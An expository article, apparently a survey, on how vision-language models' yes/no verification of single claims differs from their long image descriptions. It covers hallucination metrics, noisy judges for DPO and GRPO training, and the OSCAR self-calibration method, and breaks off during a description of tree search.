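# Checking one claim against an image and describing the whole image: how the difference is used to supervise vision-language models

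## The two tasks: describing an image and checking one claim about it

A vision-language model is a program that takes images and text as input and produces text. When asked to describe a photograph, it usually writes several fluent sentences, which often mention things the photograph does not show. Yet it often answers correctly when asked about one of those things alone. Researchers have tried to use this difference by taking a model's short answers about single facts and using them to correct long descriptions written by that model or another one.

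Kaul, Li and colleagues (2024), in *THRONE*, print a clear case. The photograph shows a fruit shop with bananas. It contains no apples, no oranges and no people. Asked for a detailed description, a model wrote six sentences, the last of which only praises the display. The other five amount to this:

> The picture shows a fruit shop with a variety of fruit. There are several bunches of bananas, some in front and some further back. The bananas lie in separate sections. There are apples and oranges too. The apples are on the left, the oranges in the middle and on the right.

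These sentences contain about a dozen atomic claims. An atomic claim states one thing about an image, and a judge can call it true or false on its own. *FAITHSCORE* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2023) counts the existence of an object, an attribute, and a relation between objects as atomic facts. Splitting a description into atomic claims is called decomposition. Here it yields "there are bananas", "there are apples", "the apples are on the left" and so on, and five of the claims are about fruit that is not in the image. A claim that the image does not support is a hallucination. The opposite failure is an omission, a fact visible in the image that the description leaves out.

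Any of the claims can become a question, such as "Is there an apple in the image?" The model in the example correctly answered all four questions, saying no for apples, oranges and people, and yes for bananas.

To describe the shop, the model has to decide what to mention, in what order and in how much detail. It writes each word after reading its own earlier words, which by the usual explanation pull it towards things that commonly go together. One mistake also leads to others. After wrongly writing that there were apples, the model went on to say where they were. To answer the question, the model only has to settle one matter that somebody else has picked out, and there are two possible answers, so random guessing would be right half the time.

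The judge is the model or person that checks the claim. It can make two kinds of error: rejecting a true claim, such as the one about the bananas, is a false alarm, and accepting a false claim, such as the one about the apples, is a missed error. This kind of checking can't detect omissions. If a price tag hangs above the bananas and the description doesn't mention it, no question built from the description will be about the price tag.

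### Counting hallucinations in descriptions: CHAIR

The usual measure for descriptions is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced. It relies on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs in which annotators marked 80 kinds of object. A script searches each caption for the names of these objects and their synonyms. It then compares what it finds with a list of what the image contains, drawn from the annotators' labels and from captions that people wrote. Two figures come out:

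- CHAIRs is the share of captions that contain at least one hallucinated object.
- CHAIRi is the share of all mentioned objects that are hallucinated.

The fruit shop description mentions three kinds of object, two of them absent from the image, so its CHAIRi is two thirds if each kind counts once. The script would report three quarters because it counts "customers" and "shoppers" as separate claims that a person is present. Both words were in the model's full wording, in phrases about how inviting the display looks.

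Wang and Lai (2026), in *CLOSE*, examined the 440 hallucinations that CHAIR counted in captions by Qwen3-VL-8B, a recent open model, and found that 127 were miscounts caused by word matching. CHAIR had counted the colour orange as the fruit, "seated" as a seat, and "no dog" as a dog. CHAIR scores also depend on the prompt. When Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked an early version of the open model LLaVA for "a short caption", 32.7% of its captions contained a hallucinated object. When they asked for "a brief description", the average caption grew from 64 to 91 words and the figure rose to 62.7%.

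CHAIR's more serious weakness is that it ignores omissions. Kaul and colleagues point out that a model could write "A natural scene" under every picture, name one real object once, and score perfectly. To measure omissions, the *AMBER* benchmark (2023) adds Cover, the share of annotated objects that the description mentions. AMBER also tests both tasks on the same set of pictures. *Image Tokens Matter* (2025) lists 1,004 images to describe and 14,216 yes/no questions about objects' existence, attributes and relations.

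### Asking about one object: POPE

For the checking task the standard test is POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), from the same 2023 work by Li and colleagues. They took 500 COCO images and wrote six questions for each, all of the form "Is there a … in the image?". Three ask about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. The result depends heavily on how the absent objects are picked, and POPE has three versions:

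- Random: any object that the image does not contain.
- Popular: the objects most frequent in the whole collection that this image happens to lack.
- Adversarial: the absent objects that most often appear together with what the image does show. A picture of a snowboarder gets a question about skis.

InstructBLIP, the best model Li and colleagues tested, answered 88.7% of the questions correctly in the random version, 81.4% in the popular one and 74.4% in the adversarial one. Three of the other models were useless for checking claims. LLaVA said yes to 99% of the adversarial questions, so it rejected almost no true claims but accepted nearly every false one, and its accuracy was 51%.

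Its successor LLaVA-1.5-7B, which many of the training experiments use, does far better. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (Jayakumar and Thilak, 2026) reports the model's answers in enough detail to separate the two kinds of checking error. The table compares these errors with those Wang and Lai counted when the same model described 500 COCO images.

| Task for LLaVA-1.5-7B | What counts as an error | Error rate | Source |
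|---|---|---|---|
| Describing | A caption with at least one absent object | 50.0% | Wang and Lai |
| Describing | A mentioned object that is absent | 14.0% | Wang and Lai |
| Checking, random absent objects | Missed error | 2.9% (43 of 1,500) | Jayakumar and Thilak |
| Checking, popular absent objects | Missed error | 7.5% (112 of 1,500) | Jayakumar and Thilak |
| Checking, adversarial absent objects | Missed error | 12.1% (182 of 1,500) | Jayakumar and Thilak |
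| Checking, present objects | False alarm | 21–22% (309 to 326 of 1,500) | Jayakumar and Thilak |

The false alarm rate is probably too high. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people recheck all the images. They found that 9.3% of the objects POPE lists as present, or roughly 140 of 1,500, are absent, and that another 13.8% are open to dispute. A model that rejects one of the absent objects is right. Only 1.7% of the objects listed as absent were labeled incorrectly.

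Reading out the judge's answer can also introduce errors, which matters for training because many methods use the judge's internal probability of "yes" as their signal. Jayakumar and Thilak examine one way of reading LLaVA-1.5's answer, which compares the scores of two vocabulary entries for "yes" and "no" that the model never produces at that point, because it produces variants that begin with a space instead. This turns 924 of the model's 1,644 "No" answers in the adversarial version into "yes", so a fairly cautious judge appears to accept claims too readily.

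### Same model, same images, same objects

The table's rows measure different things, so they do not prove that checking is easier. CHAIRi is a share of the objects that the model mentioned, while the POPE rates are shares of objects that the test's designers chose. POPE also has only three questions about absent objects per image, whereas a typical image lacks more than 70 of the 80 kinds. At a missed-error rate of 2.9%, asking LLaVA-1.5 about all of them would produce about two false yeses per image. Kaul and colleagues criticise POPE for leaving most possible hallucinations untested.

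A fair comparison of the two tasks uses the same model, images and objects for both, as Wang and Lai did. They had a model caption an image. Then they showed it the image again without the caption and asked whether each object it had mentioned was there. Depending on the model and the image set, it answered no for 44% to 62% of the objects it had hallucinated and yes for the rest.

A coin flip would deny half of these objects, so this result is unimpressive on its own. The more important result is that the model denies hallucinated objects more readily than real ones. Wang and Lai report an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.95 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, which means that a randomly drawn real object has a 90 to 95% chance of getting a higher probability of "yes" than a randomly drawn hallucinated one. Guessing would give 50%. They also used the answers while the model was writing. Whenever the model's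 own answer placed an object among the riskiest fifth, their program deleted it, banned the word and let the model continue. Without any training, this reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5 captions containing a hallucinated object from 50.0% to 30.6%, though the captions also lost 76 of the 1,232 real objects. So the model has information about the image that it doesn't use when describing it.

In the same experiment, LLaVA-1.5 accepts 12% of POPE's adversarial absent objects, while models accept 38% to 56% of the absent objects they put into their own captions. This makes sense, since a model tends to invent the objects it is most prone to seeing. A good POPE score is therefore weak evidence that a model would catch its own mistakes.

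The generation-verification gap is the difference between how well a model checks outputs and how well it produces them. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) call it the generative-discriminative gap in *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*. The gap can be positive, zero or negative, and early results suggest that a positive one can't be assumed. Li and colleagues compared captions with yes/no answers for two models from 2023. InstructBLIP mentioned 664 objects and, when asked, confirmed that all 664 were present, presumably including the few it had made up. MiniGPT-4 confirmed 961 of the 1,034 it mentioned. Checking would have corrected nothing in InstructBLIP's captions, which were very short and already contained few hallucinations. Across a larger set of models, Kaul and colleagues found that fewer hallucinations in yes/no answers did not mean fewer in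 descriptions, and that the two often moved in opposite directions. The two tasks seem to draw on partly separate abilities, and the size of the gap has to be measured for each model.

### How verdicts train a model

Verdicts can be used to correct a single caption or to train the model that writes the captions, here called the trained model. Two training methods recur in this work.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, learns from preference pairs: two responses to the same input, one marked as better. For the fruit shop, the judge might prefer a description with only bananas (y⁺) to the one with apples and oranges (y⁻). Training then minimises

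$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

where x is the image with its prompt, π is the probability that the trained model gives to a response, and π_ref is the probability under a frozen copy from before training. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how strongly the method holds the model near the frozen copy. In effect each step makes the better description likelier relative to the worse one, and the step is larger where the model currently ranks the two the wrong way round. DPO needs no separate model to turn preferences into scores. Rafailov and colleagues had human preferences in mind, but a judge that counts rejected claims can mark the pairs just as well.

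Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) uses a numerical reward instead of pairs. It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which applied it to mathematics problems. The model writes a group of responses to the same input, the judge gives each a score r, and the method converts the scores into advantages:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose the model writes four descriptions of the shop, and the judge accepts 90%, 70%, 70% and 50% of their claims. The advantages are about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training makes the first description more likely and the last one less likely, while the middle two have little effect. In the basic version, every word of a description receives the same advantage, so the accurate sentence about the bananas is penalized along with the error about the apples.

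Both methods learn only from differences between responses to the same image. If a judge scores every description too high by the same amount, GRPO removes the excess when it subtracts the mean. Mistakes that favour one response over another do harm training. For instance, if the reward is the share of claims the judge accepts, the model can raise its score by leaving things out.

### Who judges whom

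How to interpret a successful experiment depends on how capable the judge is compared with the trained model. Capability here means how well a model perceives and describes images. A model's size is only a rough guide to this.

Most commonly, the judge is a stronger model than the one being trained. Developers have often taken preference data from large proprietary models such as GPT and used it to train small open ones. If the small model improves, the reason may just be that the judge interprets images more accurately, so the improvement is weak evidence that checking a claim is easier than describing an image.

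If the judge is only as capable as the model being trained, typically because it is that model or a copy of it, an improvement can't be due to the judge having better vision. It must come from the change of task, unless training also used extra information, such as human labels for the images.

Weak-to-strong supervision, in which the judge is less capable than the model it trains, is the hardest arrangement. It also matters most if models come to describe images better than any available judge. For it to work, the advantage of answering a narrow question has to outweigh the judge's poorer perception. For some claims this advantage is not enough, because a yes-or-no question does not help a judge that cannot make out a small object in the background.

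## Why one check should be easier, and how many weak checks add up

A narrow question can make up for a judge's poor perception only if answering it is easier than describing the whole image. Researchers have proposed four reasons why it might be: errors compound in long texts, a question specifies what to look for, free text follows habits of language, and a yes-or-no question has only two possible answers. The evidence is uneven, and some of it comes from work on text, animals or people rather than on vision-language models.

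### Errors compound in a long description

If a model is right about any one claim 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all the claims in a 20-claim description right only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

A judge that checks all 20 claims with the same 5% error rate also gets all 20 verdicts right only 36% of the time. Compounding errors make flawless descriptions rare, but they don't make the judge more accurate than the describer on any one claim. Checking has a real advantage only if the error rate per claim is higher in descriptions than in verdicts.

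Long responses contain more errors. *HalluCXR* (2026), which tested models on chest X-rays, reports a rank correlation of 0.44 between the length of a response and hallucination. Length alone separated hallucinated responses from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.78. Among short answers to targeted questions, length did not predict hallucination.

But length itself may not be why longer captions contain more hallucinations. Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, recorded where hallucinated objects appear in captions by three open models, and found them mostly towards the end. They then gave the models less to describe, either by cropping each image to a central square with about a third of its area, or by putting two sentences about the image into the prompt and asking for other details. Both changes made hallucinations appear earlier,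 which would not be expected if errors simply built up as the text got longer. Their explanation is that the model runs out of objects it can recognise and keeps writing anyway. A judge asked about one object doesn't have this problem, because it can stop after a single word.

### A question names what to look for

Tsotsos (1989), in *The Complexity of Perceptual Search Tasks*, proved that visual search can be much easier when the target is known. Lomas and Tsotsos (1992), in *The Search Image Hypothesis in Animal behavior*, call a search bounded if the searcher knows the target in a form that limits the search, and unbounded if the target is unknown in advance or the search makes no use of it. Unbounded search is NP-complete in the size of the image, so every known method takes exponentially long in the worst case. Bounded search takes time proportional to the number of items on display.

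Rensink (1989), in *A New Proof of the NP-Completeness of Visual Match*, states the unbounded problem exactly. Every pixel location x has two numbers: corr(x), for how well the image matches the target there, and diff(x), for how far it departs from it. The question is whether some set of locations X′ satisfies

$$\sum_{x\in X'} \text{corr}(x) \ge C \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{x\in X'} \text{diff}(x) \le D$$

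This is a form of the knapsack problem, in which you choose items with enough total value and not too much total size. Even a 10 by 10 pixel image has 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of locations, about 10³⁰, but you can check any one set by computing two sums.

The theorem makes strong assumptions. Any set of pixels can form the target, even a scattered one, although real objects mostly occupy connected regions, and the procedure is not allowed to use its knowledge of the target to decide where to look. The result also concerns the worst case, not typical photographs. A vision-language model processes the image with limited computation and misses things, rather than searching as the theorem's procedure does. The theorem therefore makes it plausible that naming a target helps, but it doesn't show how much a given model gains.

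Lomas and Tsotsos found support for the distinction in animal behaviour. In Dawkins's 1971 experiments, chicks pecked at coloured grains of rice on a background of stones. When the grains matched the stones in colour, the chicks at first failed to take them, though they were almost certainly looking straight at them. They improved with experience, apparently because they had learned what to look for. A question about a price tag could similarly help a model by telling it what to look for.

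Naming a target can also suggest an answer. Each POPE question names an object to look for, but this did not help the early LLaVA model, which answered yes to nearly every question.

### Free text follows habits of language

Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to "language inertia", meaning that when a model writes free text, it is influenced more by which words plausibly come next than by what the image shows. In their account, asking a specific question reduces this effect.

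If they are right, a model's checking should get worse when a lot of its own text precedes the question. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*. They gave models a problem with an image and let them reason in writing. Then they cut the reasoning off at different points, added a short claim about the image, and made the model answer yes or no. GPT-5 had written ten true and ten false claims for each image. One was that a bus stood on a black flatbed trailer. GPT-5 wrote the claims without seeing the problem, so that the tested model would have to judge them from the image and not from its earlier reasoning.

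The accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, fell as its reasoning went on and ended near 50%, which is chance, even though the image was in its input the whole time. In a separate analysis of Vision-R1, a model trained for reasoning, Tian and colleagues classified 55% of the wrong answers as perception errors. The model would have avoided most of these by answering sooner, but this count is generous because it includes any error where the model was right at any of several earlier cut-off points, and some of those answers may have been lucky.

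As the text grew longer, the models' attention to the image shrank to almost nothing. Showing the image again at intervals raised accuracy by about 1.5%. But lack of attention is probably not the whole cause. When Tian and colleagues rewarded a model during training simply for attending to the image, its average score on six benchmarks rose only from 51.6 to 51.8.

Adding correct verdicts to the GRPO reward, with extra weight on claims that came late in the reasoning, worked much better. The average rose to 56.0, and the trained model judged about 90% of claims correctly at every stage. That accuracy is less impressive because the model was trained on this skill. GPT-5 wrote both the claims and the correct answers, so a stronger model supervised a weaker one. In a smaller run, claims by the older open model LLaVA-1.6-34B worked almost as well (52.0, against 52.5 with GPT-5's claims and 49.0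 with none).

This is indirect evidence about descriptions, because it concerns reasoning about a problem rather than describing a picture. But it suggests giving the judge only the image and the claim, without the describer's text.

### Yes or no is a choice between two outputs

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, sort generation-verification gaps into three classes:

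- Factual: recognising an answer is easier than recalling it, as with a name on a list.
- Computational: for many problems, checking a solution takes less work than finding one. Rensink's pixel sets are an example.
- Aesthetic: people can recognise great prose that they could not write.

They suggest that for facts, the form of the answer widens the gap in difficulty between checking and generating. A verdict is a choice among very few outputs, while a generated answer requires a sequence of choices from the whole vocabulary, each of which adds difficulty.

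Fewer options also make guessing more successful, so the raw accuracies of checking and generating are not comparable. Davidson and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score of a judge that always gives the more common verdict. If 90% of the claims are true, a judge has to be right more than 90% of the time to be useful. Asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 was right 50% of the time. When checking proposed scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones, an average of 84%. Checking therefore had a raw lead of 34 points, but guessing would have scored 50% on the yes/no questions and almost nothing on the open ones. Above chance, checking gained 34 points out of a possible 50, and generating gained about 50 out of 100. Checking is still ahead, but by less than in the raw scores.

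In their main experiment, Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, such as a cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight open models on paraphrases of them. The models learned to recognise the facts before they could produce them. The small number of possible outputs can't fully explain this, because the models reasoned in writing before each verdict. When the researchers then trained the models on changed versions of the facts, the models produced only the new answer, but often accepted both the old and the new when asked about each separately. A judge that sees one claim at a time could likewise accept two descriptions that contradict each other.

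All of this concerns facts in text, which a model has to remember. The evidence for a claim about an image is in the input, so the finding that models learn recognition first in training may not apply to images.

A theorem points the same way, again for text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that generating a valid statement implicitly requires deciding, for each candidate, whether it is valid. They prove that

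$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of a model's outputs that are wrong, and err_iiv is its error rate on the question "is it valid?". V and E are the sets of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures miscalibration, which Kalai and colleagues argue is small after the first stage of training. When erroneous statements far outnumber valid ones, as with birthdays, the model generates errors at least about twice as often as it misclassifies statements.

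The factor of two partly reflects chance again, because on facts with no pattern, a guesser misclassifies half the statements but generates almost nothing except errors. The assumptions also differ from the conditions under which a judge checks captions. The training data contain no errors, and the false statements in the test are random, whereas a judge sees errors to which a model gave a high probability. The model is also never asked a question; it counts as accepting a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|.

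### Easy and hard kinds of claim

These explanations imply that some claims should be easier to check than others, because how much of the image a judge has to inspect depends on the claim and on whether it is true.

| Claim | To confirm it, the judge needs | To refute it, the judge needs |
|---|---|---|
| There is a dog | One region with a dog | The whole image |
| There is no dog | The whole image | One region with a dog |
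| The dog is brown | The dog, in enough detail | The same |
| There are exactly three dogs | Three regions, and the rest of the image to rule out a fourth | A fourth dog, or the whole image if there are fewer |
| The dog is left of the bench | Both objects and their positions | The same, or proof that one is missing |

Experiments on human vision show that it takes longer to confirm that something is absent than to find it. Wolfe (2020) describes an experiment in which people looked for plastic among up to four patches of stone. Each extra patch added about twice as much time when there was no plastic as when there was some. A simple model in which people inspect items one by one gives roughly this ratio, because they find the target halfway through on average but have to inspect every item before saying no.

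This complicates hallucination detection. An invented object is a false claim of existence, so a judge has to search the whole image to catch it. False claims are easier to catch when they are specific. In the fruit shop description, "there are apples on the left" is easier to refute than "there are apples" because the judge only has to search one side.

To check some claims, the judge must do almost everything the describer had to do. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, make this point about medical images, where a judge may have to identify the same finding, count or position that the first answer got wrong. They had six open models answer questions from five medical datasets and then judge their own answers in a fresh context. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers. In a comparison using five models, accepting wrong answers was 22 to 34 percentage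 points more common on medical images than on general ones.

### How a noisy judge ranks two descriptions

For DPO and GRPO, a judge can be wrong about many individual claims as long as it usually scores the better of two descriptions higher.

Suppose that descriptions A and B each make 20 claims. A contains 2 false claims and B contains 5. The judge rejects 70% of false claims and 10% of true ones, and its errors are independent. The expected numbers of rejections are

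$$A: 2(0.7) + 18(0.1) = 3.2 \qquad B: 5(0.7) + 15(0.1) = 5.0$$

Deleting every claim this judge rejects would remove more true claims than false ones, because on average 1.8 of the 3.2 claims it rejects in A are true. Its rejections are still good for ranking A, the better description, above B. If the description with fewer rejections wins, A wins in 73.6% of cases, B wins in 13.5%, and 12.9% are ties. Excluding ties, A wins 84.5% of the time.

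Many weak verdicts add up because, as the number of claims grows, the expected difference in rejections grows faster than the random variation. The expected difference is the number of extra false claims times the difference between the two rejection rates, here 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. With four times as many claims in the same proportions, this difference grows fourfold, while the random variation only doubles. The judge would then pick the better description in about 97% of untied cases.

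RLAIF-V scores a description by its number of rejected claims, which is fair only if the descriptions being compared have similar lengths. If A contained another 20 claims, all true, the judge would reject 5.2 of its claims on average, and B would usually get the better score.

### When the judge shares the describer's errors

The calculation assumed that the judge is equally likely to catch any false claim. If the judge instead makes the same mistake as the describer on half of the false claims, such as taking a shadow for a dog, it rejects those claims only as often as true ones, 10% of the time. Its overall rejection rate for false claims then falls from 70% to 40%. If it shares all of the describer's mistakes, it can't tell the descriptions apart.

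False claims can also depend on each other. Suppose the five false claims in B are all about the same invented apples, so the judge rejects either all of them (70% of the time) or none. The judge's average accuracy per claim is unchanged, but its five verdicts give no more information than one.

| The judge's errors | Expected rejections, A and B | Prefers A | Tie | Prefers B | A preferred, without ties |
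|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3.2 and 5.0 | 73.6% | 12.9% | 13.5% | 84.5% |
| Half of the describer's errors shared | 2.6 and 3.5 | 57.5% | 17.0% | 25.5% | 69.3% |
| All of the describer's errors shared | 2.0 and 2.0 | 39.3% | 21.4% | 39.3% | 50.0% |
| Independent of the describer, but B's false claims stand or fall together | 3.2 and 5.0 | 69.0% | 7.2% | 23.8% | 74.4% |

Errors that the judge and describer share do more damage in training than these percentages suggest, because they recur and more data won't remove them. Random mistakes about individual pairs tend to cancel out over thousands of pairs. If the judge accepts certain false claims more readily than true ones, training will make the describer produce those false claims more often.

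Real models share errors with each other, but a model is even more likely to repeat or accept its own. Zheng and colleagues asked for descriptions of the same image with five different prompts. About 70% of the hallucinated mentions concerned an object that appeared in more than one of the five responses, so most were not random slips. Jin and colleagues had each of their six models judge wrong answers from all six, without saying which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, they found that every model favoured its own. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high if the judge had produced it. A judge that accepts half of the other models' errors would therefore accept 70% to 90% of its own.

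A different model is a better judge in this respect, though not necessarily an independent one. *HalluCXR* reports correlations between 0.11 and 0.82 in which X-ray responses different models hallucinate on. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated what such correlations cost a panel of judges. If k judges have an average correlation φ between their errors, they are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\varphi}$$

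independent votes. Kohli had nine language models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate logically. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 votes, and with the same correlation even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.6. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, when independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. The best single judge scored 71.8%. By the same formula, two judges with a correlation of 0.82 are worth 1.1 votes, and two with a correlation of 0.11 are worth 1.8.

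Hiding the proposed answer from the judge keeps it from simply agreeing, but it can still make the same mistake. When Jin and colleagues had the model solve the problem again from scratch, the new answer repeated the error or was compatible with it in 79.0% of cases where the first answer was wrong. A narrower question worked better. When the two answers disagreed, they had the model work out the smallest visible difference between them. A fresh copy of the model, which saw neither answer, then reported what the image showed on that point, and a fixed rule turned its report into a verdict. This overturned 23.9% of the wrong acceptances and 12.1% of the correct ones, so most wrong acceptances remained. The model and the image were unchanged, so the improvement came from the question and from making the verdict depend on the observation.

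## A model that checks its own captions: LLaVA-1.5 and OSCAR

A model judging its own captions has all the blind spots it had when writing them, so it is an unpromising judge. Chen and colleagues measured how many of its own hallucinations LLaVA-1.5-7B still rejects. They then built OSCAR (Online Self-Calibration), a training method in which the model being trained is also the judge. Other models also supervise themselves, such as OmniLMM, which labels its own responses in RLAIF-V, and models that choose among their own reasoning answers.

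### Asking LLaVA-1.5 about its own hallucinations

LLaVA-1.5-7B captioned 500 COCO images. For every hallucinated object found with CHAIR, Chen and colleagues asked the same model "Is there a … in the image?". One caption mentioned a clock on the wall, but the model correctly answered no when asked about it. They deleted from the captions each object for which the model answered no, then computed CHAIR again. The share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 49.0% to 36.0%, and the share of object mentions that were hallucinated fell from 14.3% to 9.3%.

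Most of the hallucinations remained after the check. Before it, 14.3% of object mentions were hallucinated, or 143 in every 1,000. Lowering that rate to 9.3% takes about 55 deletions, so the model denied roughly 39% of its hallucinations and confirmed the other 61%. Of the 245 captions that contained a hallucinated object, 180 still did after the check.

The fall from 14.3% to 9.3% is also not evidence, on its own, that LLaVA can check a claim against an image. Chen and colleagues asked only about objects they already knew to be absent, so the right answer was always "No". A model that always answered "No" would have scored perfectly without looking at the images, and answering by coin flip would have brought the figure down to 7.7%, lower than LLaVA did.

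The missing control is to ask the model the same question about the real objects in the same captions and delete those for which it answers "no". If it also answered "no" for 39% of the real objects, its answers would not help distinguish them from invented ones.

LLaVA's POPE score partly addresses this. Chen and colleagues report an F1 of 85.87%, where F1 combines the share of "Yes" answers that are right with the share of present objects that get a "Yes". Always answering "No" would give an F1 of 0 and always answering "Yes" would give 66.7%, so LLaVA is doing neither. But POPE's present objects include some that would never appear in LLaVA's captions, and some of its labels are wrong. On Neuhaus and Hein's corrected labels, Wang and Lai find an F1 of 90.6%. The false alarm rate for objects in LLaVA's own captions should therefore be lower than the 21% to 22% on POPE.

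Wang and Lai did run the control, and found that four models, tested on two image sets, denied between 1% and 9% of the real objects in their own captions. The table applies different false alarm rates to 1,000 object mentions by LLaVA, assuming LLaVA denies 39% of the hallucinated objects.

| False alarm rate for mentioned objects | Real objects deleted | Hallucinated objects deleted | Mentions still hallucinated |
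|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (real objects left alone, as in the experiment) | 0 | 55 | 9.3% |
| 1% (lowest in Wang and Lai) | 9 | 55 | 9.4% |
| 9% (highest in Wang and Lai) | 77 | 55 | 10.1% |
| 21% (POPE) | 180 | 55 | 11.5% |

Chen and colleagues' conclusion still holds, but the evidence for it comes from other researchers. LLaVA denies its hallucinated objects at least four times as often as models deny real ones. The check could still delete more real objects than hallucinated ones, because real objects are much more common, and the CHAIR score would hardly reflect the loss.

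Wang and Lai's estimate of the share of hallucinations that LLaVA denies on COCO is also higher, at 62%. The two teams used different images, and Wang and Lai counted only the first mention of each object. It isn't clear whether these differences explain the whole gap.

### Why it writes what it would deny

Chen and colleagues attribute the hallucinations to language inertia. Wang and Lai tested a version of this idea by asking LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B each question twice, once with only the image and once after the caption up to the object in question. With the caption, the models accepted 6 to 10 percentage points more of their hallucinations. But they still denied most of the objects they had denied from the image alone, and only 14% to 24% of those answers changed to "Yes".

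So the preceding text seems to explain only a small part of the gap, and being asked a question at all seems to matter more. Adding the caption also changes the format of the prompt, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the preceding text.

Part of the difficulty probably comes from the objects themselves. When Wang and Lai used one cut-off for the whole caption, set to reject the riskiest 35% of mentions, their check wrongly rejected 5% to 18% of the real objects in the first fifth of the captions and 30% to 50% in the last fifth. The judge had not seen the caption, so the text before an object can't have caused the increase. Models apparently mention the objects with the lowest confidence late in the caption.

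Hallucinations that the model confirms are harder to catch, because their "Yes" probabilities overlap with those of real objects. The model's internal activations contain more information than its answer. Wang and Lai trained a linear classifier on these activations, without human labels for the training examples. It placed 68% to 82% of the confirmed hallucinations among the riskiest 35% of mentions, but only 17% to 29% of the confirmed real objects.

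### Copying a stronger model's descriptions made things worse

The usual alternative to self-checking is to learn from a better model. Chen and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B write detailed descriptions of images and fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B to reproduce them, using 2,500, 5,000, 7,500 or 10,000 descriptions. Qwen3-VL has the better POPE score (88.91%), but every fine-tuned LLaVA scored below the original, and more data made the scores worse. With 10,000 descriptions, the share of AMBER descriptions containing a hallucination doubled.

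| LLaVA-1.5-7B, fine-tuned on 10,000 descriptions | AMBER descriptions with a hallucination | Mentions that are hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 31.2% | 7.6% |
| By Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.7% | 9.2% |
| By LLaVA itself | 30.6% | 7.5% |
| Preferred by OSCAR | 15.4% | 4.5% |

They attribute this to a "supervision-perception mismatch". The stronger model describes details that LLaVA can't make out, such as a computer mouse near a laptop or a floor lamp in the background. LLaVA can't learn to see these things from the text, so it learns that descriptions contain such details and makes some up. In their example, it invents a mirror, a poster and a blue wall.

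This is plausible, but much of the doubling may come from longer descriptions. When Wang and Lai ran both original models on AMBER, Qwen3-VL's descriptions were three times as long as LLaVA's (296 tokens, or word pieces, against 97), and 60.1% of them contained a hallucination. If LLaVA had only learned to write at the same length as its teacher, Qwen3-VL, we would expect its rate to be near 60% too. Qwen3-VL hallucinates about as often per mention as LLaVA does, and its advantage is that it mentions more of the annotated objects (74.5% against 51.7%). Chen and colleagues' comparison doesn't include coverage for the fine-tuned models, so some of the extra hallucinations may have come with extra correct detail. Length is a weaker explanation for the rise in hallucinations per mention, and it doesn't directly explain the lower POPE scores.

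Yanuka, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence for the mismatch in *Bridging the Visual Gap*. They fine-tuned small models on detailed captions written by people, so the models were not copying a teacher model's hallucinations. For a second version of the captions, they turned the details into questions and had the small model answer each one several times. If more than 20% of its answers to a question were wrong, Google's Gemini model removed the detail or made it less specific, for instance by changing "three limousines" to "vehicles".

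Human raters found that 33.4% of the claims by a 7B LLaVA were false after training on the original captions, and 17.1% after training on the adapted ones. Its descriptions also shrank from 109 words to 55 and covered 31.8% of the reference facts instead of 48.1%. That is a large loss of detail, and the raters saw only 20 images per model. But captions that Yanuka and colleagues had shortened by dropping sentences gave a worse trade-off on their automatic measures, so the choice of which details are removed seems to matter.

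Qwen3-VL supplied text for LLaVA to imitate and never assessed what LLaVA wrote. Because neither experiment tested judging, Qwen3-VL's failure as a teacher isn't evidence that strong models are poor judges.

### How OSCAR builds its training data

OSCAR has LLaVA write many alternative descriptions of an image, scores them, and trains the model to prefer the higher-scoring ones. It organises the alternatives as a tree in which each node is an unfinished description and each branch adds one sentence. To choose which branches to explore, it uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used in game-playing programs.

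1. Selection. Starting from the empty description, the search picks the sentence a that maximises

$$Q(s,a) + c\,p(a\mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here s is the description so far, Q is the current estimate of how good the outcome will be after adding sentence a, and p is the model's probability for that sentence, adjusted for length. N is the number of earlier visits, and c sets the balance between promising sentences and little-explored ones.

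2. Expansion. When the search reaches the end of a branch, the model samples several possible next sentences. The program discards near-duplicates.

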